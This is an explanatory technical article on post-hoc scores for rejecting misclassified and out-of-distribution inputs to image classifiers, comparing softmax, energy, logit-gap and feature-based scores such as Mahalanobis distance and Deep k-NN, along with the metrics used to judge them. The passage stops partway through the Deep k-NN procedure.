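# Feature-based and logit-based scores for rejecting misclassified and novel inputs: softmax, energy, Deep k-NN and ViM compared

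## What a rejection score does and how it is judged

An image classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes, with no option for "none of these". A classifier of dog breeds therefore names a breed whether it is given a blurred spaniel, a breed missing from its training data or a photograph of a teapot. A system built on such a classifier must also decide whether to use the label or to reject the input and send it to a person or a slower model. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, date the idea of rejecting inputs to Chow's work on character recognition in 1957.

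The usual rejection rule computes one score for each input and accepts the prediction when the score is high enough. Many of these scores are post-hoc, meaning that they are computed from an already trained classifier and don't change its predictions. Some, such as the maximum softmax probability (MSP) and the energy score, use only the classifier's outputs. Mahalanobis distance and Deep k-NN use its internal representation, and Virtual-logit Matching (ViM) uses both. Published rankings of these scores often disagree, partly because researchers have tested them on different tasks with similar names.

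### From input to decision

A neural network classifier works in two stages. The encoder, which is every layer except the last, turns the input into a vector of numbers, the features h. The last layer is linear and computes one number for each known class. These numbers are the logits, z = Wh + b, where training has fixed the matrix W and the vector b. The class with the largest logit is the prediction. A function called softmax then converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

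p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The linear layer and softmax both lose information. The network that Gogulapati (2026) trained in *ShiftGuard* has 512 features and ten logits, so the features can move in at least 502 independent directions without changing any logit. Softmax drops a little more, since logits of 12, 11 and 10 give exactly the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. The information that the linear layer drops has no influence on which class the network picks, but it may still show that an input is unlike the training data. Much of the dispute between feature-based and logit-based scores is about how useful that information is.

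A rejection score S assigns a number to each input x, and the system accepts the prediction when S(x) ≥ t for some threshold t. The sets of inputs that a threshold can select depend only on the order of the scores, so S doesn't have to be a probability. Jaeger and colleagues separate ranking from calibration, and a score can have either one without the other. If a score is calibrated, predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct 80% of the time.

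The user of a score still has to choose the threshold t. Gogulapati chose one for a classifier that sorts small photographs into the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 dataset and gets 7.1% of the test images wrong. For each candidate threshold, Gogulapati used another 1,000 labelled images to compute an upper confidence bound on the error rate among accepted predictions, then kept the most permissive threshold whose bound stayed below 5%. With the entropy of the softmax output as the score, this rule accepted 84.8% of the test images, and 2.05% of the accepted predictions were wrong. This error rate is well below 5% because an upper bound computed from a small sample has to be conservative.

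The guarantee also assumes that future inputs come from the same population as the 1,000. Jaeger and colleagues tried a similar procedure on CIFAR-100, a dataset with a hundred classes. Their limits on the error rate were reliable for ordinary test images but began to fail on artificially corrupted ones.

### What can go wrong

Jaeger and colleagues sort failures by their source, using a hypothetical classifier that tells apes from bears. The classifier may mislabel an ordinary ape, perhaps because the picture shows too little of the animal. Under covariate shift, the input looks different from the training data but "ape" is still the right answer, as with a blurred picture of an ape or a species absent from the training data. The classifier may well label such an input correctly. If the input is novel, meaning neither ape nor bear, every possible prediction is wrong. Novel inputs can be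 similar to the training classes, such as a meerkat, or very different from them, such as a house number.

Covariate shift is common in applications. A hospital faces it when it adopts a classifier trained elsewhere, and *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tests a chest X-ray classifier in that situation. Many predictions on shifted inputs are still correct, so a system has to reject the mistakes without rejecting every shifted input.

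Whether an input is shifted or novel depends on the classifier's classes. An unseen species of ape is a shifted input for a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears, but a novel input for one that distinguishes ape species.

### The same inputs, grouped in two ways

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) present together two problems that largely separate fields now study. Misclassification detection separates wrong predictions from correct ones, using only inputs from known classes. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection separates novel inputs from all known-class inputs, including those the classifier gets wrong.

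Someone who relies on the classifier's labels wants to accept the correct predictions and reject all the others, whatever made them wrong. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) calls this task unknown detection. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, call it selective classification in the presence of OOD data.

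The goals of OOD detection and safe use differ only for misclassified inputs from known classes, which should be accepted in OOD detection but rejected for safe use. Xia and Bouganis point out that a new score can therefore improve OOD detection in two ways. It can push the scores of novel inputs further below those of correct predictions, which helps with both goals. It can also raise the scores of misclassified inputs towards those of correct predictions, which makes the classifier more dangerous to use.

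Eight inputs are enough to show it. Six belong to known classes, and the classifier gets four of them right. Two scores, A and B, rate the same predictions:

| Inputs | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Four correct predictions | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 |
| Two wrong predictions on known classes | 0.85, 0.75 | 0.3, 0.2 |
| Two novel inputs | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.25 |

### Judging the order: AUROC and FPR95

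The most common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen input that should be accepted ranks above a randomly chosen one that should be rejected, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. It needs no threshold, and on a small set one can compute it by counting the correctly ordered pairs.

Pairing each of the six known inputs with each of the two novel ones gives 12 pairs. Score A orders all of them correctly, for an AUROC of 1.0. Score B orders nine correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75, because the wrong prediction at 0.3 falls below the novel input at 0.4, and the one at 0.2 falls below both novel inputs. Pairing the four correct predictions with the other four inputs, wrong predictions and novel inputs together, gives 16 pairs. Score A orders 11 of these correctly, for an AUROC of 0.69, and score B orders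 all 16 correctly, for 1.0. An OOD benchmark would therefore rank A first, although B is the better choice for a user who wants correct labels.

Scores A and B separate correct predictions from novel inputs equally well, since both rank every correct prediction above every novel input. B is a worse OOD detector than A only because it ranks the classifier's mistakes low. On the known classes, A does worse than chance at separating correct from wrong predictions, with an AUROC of 3/8.

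FPR95 is the share of inputs to reject that are still accepted when the threshold is set to keep 95% of the inputs to accept. Lower is better. With so few inputs, the threshold must keep every input to accept. As an OOD detector, A has an FPR95 of 0. B has an FPR95 of 1 because it ranks its lowest known-class input below both novel ones, so a threshold that keeps that input also accepts both novel ones. For safe use, FPR95 is 0.5 for A and 0 for B.

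The effect does not depend on the tiny sample. Suppose a classifier has 80% accuracy on its known classes, and a score ranks every correct prediction above all mistakes and novel inputs, which are mixed at random. No other order would serve the user better, yet as an OOD detector this score has an AUROC of only 0.90 and an FPR95 of 75%. A threshold that keeps 95% of known-class inputs has to accept three quarters of the mistakes, and therefore also accepts three quarters of the novel inputs mixed with them.

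Jaeger and colleagues object to OOD evaluation because researchers say they aim to catch a classifier's failures, then test for an "outlier" label that has nothing to do with whether the classifier failed. In their own tests on novel inputs, Jaeger and colleagues therefore remove the mistakes on known classes from the test set. In the example, this would give A and B the same perfect result. It stops penalising B but also hides the fault in A, which then shows up only in a separate test on known classes.

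Measurements also show the gap between the two tasks. *MOOD* (2026) benchmarks OOD scores for models that predict material properties. Some of these scores had an average AUROC close to chance, but rejecting the inputs they ranked as most anomalous still lowered the prediction error in most settings.

AUROC ignores how common failures are, which matters when they are rare. Hendrycks and Gimpel report an AUROC of 97% for detecting the mistakes of a handwritten-digit classifier with an error rate of 1.7%. They also report an area under the precision-recall curve of 48%. This measure averages the share of real mistakes among the rejected inputs as the threshold moves, so on that average, roughly half of the rejections would discard a correct prediction.

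### Counting the errors that get through: AURC and AUGRC

A user also cares how many errors the classifier makes before any rejection, which AUROC leaves out but the risk-coverage curve includes. Coverage is the share of predictions that the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them. AURC, the area under the curve, averages the selective risk over all coverages, and lower is better. The simplest version sorts the inputs by score, computes the error rate among the top one, the top two and so on, and takes the mean. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) counts each accepted novel input as an error when the test set contains novel inputs.

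For score A, the successive error rates are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4, 2/5, 2/6, 3/7 and 4/8, which gives an AURC of 0.374. For score B, the first four error rates are 0 and the rest are 1/5, 2/6, 3/7 and 4/8, which gives 0.183. This is the lowest possible AURC here, since four of the eight predictions are wrong and full coverage accepts them all.

Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC because of this dependence on the classifier. Some methods change how the network is trained, which changes the mistakes they then have to detect. On the CIFAR datasets, ConfidNet, an added network that learns to estimate how reliable each prediction is, had a better AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout, which averages the softmax probability over many passes with random units switched off. But dropout had also made the classifier more accurate, and on CIFAR-100 it had the better AURC, 0.067 against 0.073 for ConfidNet. This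 problem does not arise when post-hoc scores are compared on one fixed classifier.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that AURC puts too much weight on the few failures at the top of the ranking. Among eight inputs, moving a failure from first place to second lowers AURC by 1/8, while moving one from seventh to eighth lowers it by 1/56.

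In one case on CIFAR-10, a method had both the more accurate classifier and the better ranking, yet the worse AURC. Four of the 446 failures, all in the most confident quarter or so of the predictions, accounted for much of the worse score. The images behind the most confident failures were ambiguous or mislabeled, so the metric was partly measuring noise in the dataset.

Their replacement, AUGRC, changes the denominator. It averages the generalised risk, the share of all inputs that are both wrong and accepted, where AURC divides by the accepted inputs only. Every step down the ranking then counts the same, 1/64 in the example. With acc for the share of correct predictions in the whole test set, and AUROC for correct predictions against all failures,

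AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½ (1 − acc)²

The result lies between 0 and ½, and lower is better. It is the probability that, of two inputs drawn at random, the first is a failure and outranks the second. In the example acc is one half, so A has an AUGRC of 0.203 and B has one of 0.125. Adding up the contributions of the individual failures gives the same figures. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, gives the contribution of a failure at rank r, counting from zero, as (n − r − ½)/n², and these sum to 13/64 for A and 8/64 for B. Kuboyama also warns that a slightly different way of summing can change which of two candidates scores better.

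Traub and colleagues compared 13 methods on six datasets, and the top three changed on five of them when AUGRC replaced AURC. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) explains that two post-hoc scores on the same classifier share the same acc in the formula, so AUGRC must rank them exactly as AUROC does. AUGRC is still useful for expressing the difference in errors let through, but it cannot independently confirm the AUROC ranking. AURC can produce a different order, but its emphasis on the top of the ranking suits few systems other than those that accept only a small, very confident fraction of inputs.

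When a test set contains both mistakes and novel inputs, their proportions affect the result. If the example had eight easy novel inputs instead of two, A's AUROC for separating correct predictions from everything else would rise from 0.69 to 0.875, even though A would handle the mistakes as badly as before. Xia and Bouganis find that the relative performance of real scores changes with the proportion of novel inputs, which users seldom know in advance.

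A single score with a single threshold may also be the wrong design. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) proves that the best rule must balance detecting mistakes against separating known from novel inputs, and builds its rule from two scores. Li and colleagues give each of two scores its own threshold and accept a prediction only if it clears both. To evaluate such systems, they propose DS-F1 and DS-AURC. DS-F1 is the best balance, over all pairs of thresholds, between the share of accepted predictions that are correct and the share of known-class inputs that the system accepts and classifies correctly. DS-AURC averages the lowest error rates available at each level of coverage.

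Their opening example compares two networks trained on CIFAR-100, one in the ordinary way and one with CutMix, a technique that pastes patches of one training image into another. The CutMix network was better at recognising handwritten digits as novel but worse at ranking its own mistakes, so testing these abilities separately did not show which network was better overall. The ordinary network did better on both joint measures. However, these measures use the best thresholds, chosen with the test labels, and a user who must fix thresholds beforehand may not reach the same performance.

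## The case for logits: softmax probability, maximum logit and energy

Scores computed from the logits need no training data and no access to the inside of the network. The three best-known ones take a line each. With z_max for the largest logit,

MSP = exp(z_max) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

maximum logit = z_max

energy score = log Σ_j exp(z_j)

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proposed the energy score, which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. The paper follows the physics convention of defining energy as the negative of this quantity, so familiar inputs have low energy and high scores. The largest logit dominates the sum, which makes the energy score a smoothed version of the maximum logit, z_max. The score lies between z_max and z_max plus the logarithm of the number of classes, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand.

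### Level and lead

Taking the logarithm of the MSP formula links all three scores:

log MSP = z_max − log Σ_j exp(z_j) = maximum logit − energy score

Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so MSP depends only on how far the top class leads the rest. The energy score also depends on the overall level of the logits. The maximum logit equals the energy score plus log MSP, so it reflects both the overall level and the top class's lead.

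Two inputs to a three-class network show how much this matters:

| Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 9, 0) | 0.73 | 10 | 10.3 |
| (4, 0, 0) | 0.96 | 4 | 4.0 |

MSP ranks the logits (4, 0, 0) above (10, 9, 0), while maximum logit and energy do the reverse. The logits (10, 9, 0) might come from a dog that is clearly either a spaniel or a setter. The prediction has a fair chance of being wrong, but the dog is probably not a novel input. In (4, 0, 0), one class is clearly ahead but its logit is small, as might happen with a novel input. Because energy gives high ratings even when two known classes are nearly tied, it is weak at detecting the classifier's own mistakes.

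### Why reject where the top probability is low

The best argument for maximum softmax probability (MSP) comes from decision theory. Suppose a wrong prediction has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c. If the network's probabilities are right, accepting a prediction has an expected loss of 1 − MSP, the chance that the prediction is wrong. Accepting therefore has a lower expected loss than rejecting whenever MSP is above 1 − c. Chow's rule is to accept in these cases and reject otherwise, and no other rule based on the same input has a lower expected loss.

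The rule doesn't need exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the threshold is 0.8 and the decision is the same whether the top probability is 0.88 or 0.96. The rule does assume that all mistakes are equally bad. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) states the problem with a general loss that can differ for each kind of mistake. If missing a tumour is worse than a false alarm, the system should compare the expected loss of its best label with the loss from rejecting, which requires the probabilities of all classes.

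Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, the average of −log p for the true class, which favours the probabilities that Chow's rule requires. If 70% of the inputs that look a certain way are spaniels, this loss is lowest when the network gives "spaniel" a probability of 0.7 for them. Cross-entropy does not favour any particular value of the energy score.

In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) bound how far real networks fall short of an oracle that accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. The bound is the sum of five terms: unavoidable label noise, the limits of the model, ranking errors, limited sample size, and a remainder for imperfect optimisation and distribution shift. When MSP is the score, a better fit to the true class probabilities tends to reduce both the ranking errors and the error from the model's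 limits.

Recalibrating the probabilities afterwards helps much less, because it rarely changes how inputs are ranked. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides all logits by one constant T before softmax. This can change the ranking. At T = 1, the logits (4, 0, 0) give a higher maximum softmax probability than (10, 9, 0), but at T = 10 they give a lower one, 0.43 compared with 0.44. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, however, temperature scaling improved calibration but not ranking.

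The early evidence for MSP came from experiments by Hendrycks and Gimpel, who tested it in 2016 on small networks for images, text and speech. It detected mistakes with an AUROC of 93% on CIFAR-10, 87% on CIFAR-100 and 82% on the sentiment of film reviews. Results varied more for novel or unusual inputs. The AUROC was 95% for distinguishing photographs of scenes from CIFAR-10 images, 75% for detecting newsgroup topics left out of training, and only 61% for detecting words from blogs with a grammar tagger trained on newspaper text.

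The same experiments showed that MSP can rank inputs well even when it is a poor estimate of probability. The digit classifier gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. Real digits usually scored higher still, so MSP separated them from the noise with an AUROC of 90%. These networks are long out of date, but MSP is still the standard of comparison. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) calls it "the canonical failure-prediction baseline".

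### Energy and the density of inputs

Chow's rule assumes that every input belongs to a known class. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives the best rule for a mixture of known and novel inputs. This rule combines the top class probability with a density ratio, which compares how common an input is among known-class and novel inputs. Without novel inputs, it reduces to Chow's rule.

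Supporters of energy hold that the logits already contain some of this missing density. *Joint Energy-based Model Training for Better Calibrated Natural Language Understanding Models* (2021) sets out the derivation, which goes back to work by Grathwohl and others in 2019. Softmax makes the probability of class y, given the input x, proportional to exp(z_y). One can go further and define a joint probability of input and label,

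p(x, y) = exp(z_y) / Z

where Z is a single constant for all inputs. Summing over the labels gives

log p(x) = energy score − log Z

Under this definition, ranking inputs by energy is the same as ranking them by density.

The definition is consistent with the softmax output, but cross-entropy training doesn't enforce it. *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) points out that adding any quantity c(x) that depends on the input to all of that input's logits leaves the class probabilities unchanged. The cross-entropy therefore stays the same, while the energy score shifts by c(x). As a result, two networks with identical predictions and training loss can rank inputs by energy in completely different orders.

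Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, construct such a pair. In one dimension, take two equally common classes, each normally distributed with variance 1, centred at 2 and −2. One network has the logits −(x − 2)²/2 and −(x + 2)²/2. Another has 2x − 2 and −2x − 2, as a linear layer would produce. The difference between the two logits is 4x in both networks, so their class probabilities are identical. Now compare a typical input at x = 2 with a remote one at x = 10:

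| | Energy score at x = 2 | Energy score at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic logits | 0.0 | −32.0 |
| Linear logits | 2.0 | 18.0 |

With quadratic logits, energy follows the density and the remote input scores far lower than the typical one, but with linear logits it scores far higher. MSP also fails here, because it is above 0.999 at both points. Morteza and Li replace the logits with distances between features, so their score is feature-based.

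Liu and colleagues argue that training raises the energy score of familiar inputs, because it raises the logit of the true class and that logit dominates the sum. This is partly right, but the gradient of cross-entropy lowers the other logits by the same total amount. A gradient step therefore leaves the average logit unchanged, and the energy score rises only as the true class's logit grows relative to the others. Whether unfamiliar inputs get lower energy scores depends on how the network generalises, which has to be measured.

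"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" compares energy with maximum softmax probability (MSP) on a WideResNet, a type of convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. Across six sets of novel images, including textures, house numbers and scenes, energy lowered the average FPR95, the share of novel images accepted when 95% of CIFAR-10 images are accepted, from 51.04% to 33.01%. In one example, a CIFAR-10 image and a house number had almost the same MSP, 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

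The gain looks much smaller in AUROC, which rose from 90.90% to 91.88%. On textures and house numbers, MSP had the higher AUROC even though its FPR95 was worse. Shifts in the scores of the lowest-scoring known-class inputs can change FPR95 a lot while barely improving the overall ranking.

The gain in FPR95 also failed to carry over to another network. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and found an average FPR95 of 37.2% for MSP and 48.3% for energy. Some of their novel images differed from those in the earlier study, but MSP also had the lower FPR95 on the textures, house numbers and scenes that both teams used. The two scores were again close in AUROC, at 89.8% for MSP and 90.0% for energy. The 18-point improvement therefore can't be assumed for other networks or thresholds.

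Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned their network to control the level of the energy score, adding a loss penalty for training images that scored too low and outlier images that scored too high. Average FPR95 dropped to 3.3%. This method requires retraining and a large collection of outlier images, so it is no longer post-hoc.

### Using the other logits better

The maximum logit ignores every class except the top one, while MSP and energy each use the other classes in a fixed way. Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* that high logits for those other classes raise the energy score but lower MSP. Which effect is better depended on the network. With the thousand-class ImageNet dataset as the known data, MSP did best on a ResNet-50d, with an average FPR95 of 77.8%, compared with 80.3% for the maximum logit and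 86.1% for energy. On a MobileNetV3, energy did best at 64.3%, followed by the maximum logit at 66.4% and MSP at 75.0%.

The ATLI score ranks an input's logits by size, then adds the logits at certain ranks to the largest one or subtracts them from it. The ranks and signs are set by comparing training images with artificial outliers. Across six networks, ATLI's FPR95 averaged 47.8%, compared with 54.5% for the maximum logit.

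Other scores keep the softmax probabilities but use all of them. The most familiar is entropy, −Σ p_k log p_k, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) lists several related scores, such as collision entropy, −log Σ p_k². With two classes, all of these rank inputs as MSP does, because the top probability determines the other one. With more classes the rankings can differ, though Hendrycks and Gimpel found that a measure equivalent to entropy gave results very similar to MSP's.

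Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, got more out of the same probabilities by making the entropy far more sensitive to small ones. Their score is

GEN = −Σ p_k^γ (1 − p_k)^γ

with γ = 0.1, where the sum runs over the most probable 10% of the classes. In ordinary entropy, a class with a probability of 0.0001 contributes almost nothing compared with a class at 0.5. In GEN it contributes nearly half as much. The score can therefore separate two confident predictions if one of them leaves slightly more probability on other classes. The cut-off at 10% is there because hundreds of tiny, random probabilities would otherwise swamp the sum.

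They tested six ImageNet networks on four sets of novel images. The average AUROC, in per cent, was:

| Network | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy | GEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | 77.0 | 78.4 | 77.4 | 80.0 |
| RepVGG | 78.0 | 77.5 | 76.3 | 81.3 |
| ResNet-50-D | 78.0 | 75.5 | 71.3 | 82.8 |
| ViT | 89.3 | 94.6 | 94.9 | 94.3 |
| DeiT | 79.4 | 76.8 | 72.8 | 84.6 |
| Swin | 87.6 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 91.5 |

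GEN came first on five networks and slightly behind energy and the maximum logit on the ViT, a vision transformer. Its lead is less uniform in FPR95, since on BiT it accepted 81.0% of the novel inputs and MSP accepted 78.7%. Liu, Lochman and Zach show that γ = 0.1 and the 10% cut-off work well on the same novel images used in the comparison, which might favour GEN. To address this, they also tested GEN on two scene datasets, where it again did better than the other scores that need no training data.

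LogitGap, the score that Liang and colleagues introduced in 2025, is simpler still. It is the average distance from the largest logit to the others:

LogitGap = z_max − (mean of the other logits)

The mean usually covers only the highest-ranked classes, by default the top 20%, because the lowest logits are much the same for known and novel inputs. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 where energy did badly, LogitGap had an average FPR95 of 34.9% and an AUROC of 90.6%, against 41.0% and 90.3% for GEN. Liang and colleagues also tested it on CLIP, a network that classifies images by matching them with written class names. With ImageNet as the known classes, FPR95 was 81.6% for energy, 78.8% for MSP and 75.2% for LogitGap, which means LogitGap still accepted about three quarters of the novel images.

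LogitGap can be computed from the softmax probabilities alone, because the gap between the largest logit and another logit z_j equals log(p_max / p_j). Like MSP, it doesn't change when a constant is added to every logit. So Liang and colleagues can't be quite right to attribute the improvement to information about the size of the logits that softmax destroys. LogitGap differs from MSP in how it weights the classes. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so MSP depends almost entirely on the classes whose logits are closest to the largest, while LogitGap gives every class in its average the same weight. For the logits (10, 9, 0) and (4, 0, 0), LogitGap averaged over all three classes is 5.5 and 4, which ranks them in the same order as energy. If the average covers only the top two classes, the values are 1 and 4, which ranks them in the same order as MSP.

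The theorem that LogitGap has an FPR no higher than that of MSP is proved only for temperatures above 2(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. For ImageNet this is 1,998, while ordinary softmax has a temperature of 1. At very high temperatures, MSP ranks inputs almost exactly as LogitGap over all classes does, because the exponentials become nearly linear. The case for LogitGap therefore rests on the experiments.

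Like MSP, GEN and LogitGap discard the level of the logits, which is the only information that energy keeps and MSP loses. Both still usually do better than energy in these comparisons. On most of the networks tested, making fuller use of the differences between logits improved the detection of novel inputs more than keeping the level did. The ViT and the MobileNetV3 are exceptions. These results don't cover mistakes on known classes.

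### When rounding erases the order

In practice, rounding can erase MSP's ranking of the most confident predictions. A confident network produces probabilities extremely close to 1, such as 0.999999999, which the usual 32-bit format can't distinguish from 1. Once the top logit leads the rest by about 17, softmax in 32-bit arithmetic returns exactly 1, so leads of 18 and 30 get the same score. This happens at a lead of about 8 in 16-bit arithmetic and about 37 in 64-bit arithmetic.

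Jaeger and colleagues came across the problem while running their benchmark, when they stored logits in 16 bits to save disk space and MSP suddenly got worse. Returning to 32 bits did not fully cure it. They then measured how well MSP detected mistakes at each precision. For a ViT that classified 98.8% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, the results were:

| Precision | Share of inputs with rounding errors | Misclassification AUROC |
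|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 92.2% | 69.3% |
| 32-bit | 81.8% | 85.9% |
| 64-bit | 1.9% | 94.9% |

Every row used the same network and predictions, and only the arithmetic of the score changed. Going from 32 to 64 bits raised AUROC by 9 points and reduced AURC from 0.0035 to 0.00095. A less confident convolutional network on the same dataset had an AUROC of 93.7% at both 32 and 64 bits. Rounding matters only when it leaves mistakes and correct predictions tied, so high confidence alone doesn't determine how much harm it does. On photographs from wildlife cameras, 15% of the ViT's scores had rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic, but the AUROC changed by just 0.03 points.

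Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64 bits before softmax, or dividing them by a temperature first. Temperature scaling may change the order slightly, as in the example at T = 10. A third option is to rank inputs by the log-odds of the predicted class, which is the largest logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other logits. This score gives exactly the order that MSP would have without rounding, and it has no ceiling at 1.

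The maximum logit, the energy score and most feature-based scores also have no such ceiling. A comparison in 32-bit arithmetic can therefore put MSP at a disadvantage, most of all on accurate vision transformers. Jaeger and colleagues warn that this affects the published literature on OOD detection too, so a reported improvement over MSP on such a network is hard to interpret unless the researchers state the precision they used.

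## The case for features: residual, Mahalanobis distance and Deep k-NN

Feature-based scores measure how far the feature vector h, the input to the last layer, lies from the features of the training data. They can therefore use information that the last layer discards when it computes the logits.

### What the last layer loses

The last layer computes z = Wh + b. If n is a vector for which Wn = 0, then

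W(h + n) + b = Wh + b

and adding n to the features leaves every logit as it was. The vectors with this property make up the null space of W. Any multiple of n also belongs to it, so the features can move arbitrarily far from the training data without changing the prediction, MSP or energy. Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, illustrate this with an image to which they add heavy noise. A person would discard the result at once, but the network's output is the same as for the original.

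With d features and K classes, the null space has at least d − K dimensions. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so with ImageNet's thousand classes at least 1,048 dimensions have no influence on the logits. SwinV2-B, a vision transformer, has 1,024 features, which guarantees only 24 such dimensions. ViT-B has 768 features, fewer than the number of classes, so its last layer normally has no null space, and one could in principle recover the features exactly from the logits. Feature-based scores can still do better on such a network, even though its logits lose no information, because they compare an input with the training data and MSP and energy don't.

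A toy network with three features and two classes makes the loss concrete. The weights are (1, 0, 0) for the first class and (0, 1, 0) for the second, with no bias, so the logits are simply the first two features. The third feature has no effect on them. There are four training examples, with features (5, 0, 0.5) and (5, 0, −0.5) in the first class and (0, 5, 0.5) and (0, 5, −0.5) in the second. Now three new inputs arrive:

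- a = (5, 0, 0.5), which coincides with a training example
- b = (5, 0, 1), whose third feature is twice as large as any in training
- c = (2.6, 2.5, 0.5), which lies between the two classes

Inputs a and b both have the logits (5, 0) and an MSP of 0.99, so no logit-based score can separate them. Input c has the logits (2.6, 2.5) and an MSP of 0.52.

### NuSA and the residual

The most direct use of the null space is to measure how much of the feature vector lies in it. The score of Cook and colleagues, called NuSA for null space analysis, is

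NuSA = (length of the part of h outside the null space) / (length of h)

NuSA equals 1 when the last layer uses the whole vector, and it falls as more of the vector lies in the null space. In the example, it is 0.995 for a, 0.991 for c and 0.981 for b.

Cook and colleagues trained small networks with the NuSA ratio as an extra term in the loss, rather than using NuSA as a post-hoc score. They treated five CIFAR-10 classes as known and the other five as novel, and averaged the results over all 252 possible splits. NuSA did better than several general-purpose outlier detectors but worse than three others, one of which used nearest neighbours. The loss as printed is also hard to reconcile with the test, because it penalises a high ratio, which pushes known inputs into the null space, while the test rejects inputs that lie there.

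In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) computed NuSA on BiT, an already trained ImageNet network. NuSA detected texture images with an AUROC of 95.5%, higher than the logit-based and softmax-based scores they compared it with.

They also tested the residual, a score that takes its directions from the training data instead of from W. The method first moves the origin of the feature space to o = −W⁺b, where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W. This shift removes the bias from the logits. The shifted training features form the rows of a matrix X. The eigenvectors of XᵀX with the D largest eigenvalues span the principal subspace, which contains the main directions of the training features. The residual is the length of the component of h − o orthogonal to this subspace, and a large residual suggests a novel input.

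In the toy network, XᵀX is diagonal with entries 50, 50 and 1. With D = 2, the principal subspace is the plane of the first two features, and the residual is the absolute value of the third. It is 0.5 for a and c, and 1.0 for b. The residual detects b, which the logits miss, but gives c the same score as a training example.

The lack of class information also affects results on real data. On BiT, the residual did better than NuSA on both textures and plant photographs from the iNaturalist collection, but both scores were relatively weak on the plants. Wang and colleagues explain that recognising an unfamiliar plant takes fine distinctions between classes, and neither score uses class information. Their own method, ViM, adds the logits for this reason. Results also depend on the network. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports that scores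 built on such subspaces do poorly on a ResNet-50, and attributes this to the quality of the network's features.

### Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input lies from each class, in units of the variation that is normal for the training data. Lee and others proposed it for this task in 2018. From the training features one computes the mean μ_k of each class k and one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features scatter around their class means and which all classes share. The squared distance to class k and the resulting score are

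d_k² = (h − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_k)

score = −min_k d_k²

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary little. The method amounts to modelling each class as a normal distribution with its own mean and a shared covariance.

Expanding the square shows how this score relates to the logits:

−½ d_k² = (μ_kᵀ Σ⁻¹ h − ½ μ_kᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_k) − ½ hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h

The bracket is a linear function of the features, the same kind that the last layer computes. The final term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax, and training doesn't force the logits to include it. The linear logits in Morteza and Li's one-dimensional example lack this term, which is why energy failed there.

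The toy training set is too small for Mahalanobis distance, because its features don't vary within a class along the first two axes, so Σ has no inverse. With an assumed variance of 0.25 along all three axes, the squared distances to the nearest class are 1 for a, 4 for b and 49 for c. Unlike MSP and the residual, Mahalanobis distance therefore flags both unusual inputs.

A variant, relative Mahalanobis distance, also fits a single normal distribution to all training features, ignoring the classes, and subtracts the distance to it from the distance to each class. This is meant to discount deviations that carry little information about class membership, which should help with novel inputs that resemble the known classes.

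### Deep k-NN

Real features may not follow normal distributions. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test of normality on the features of each class, and the features failed it. Their alternative, Deep k-NN, makes no assumption about the shape of the classes:

1. Run every training image through the network and collect its features.
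2. Divide each feature vector by its length, so that all of them have length 1, and store the results.
3. For a new input, compute the features and divide them by their length in the same way.
4. Measure the distance from this vector to every stored one and sort the distances.
5. Take the k-th smallest distance, r_k, and use −r_k as the score.

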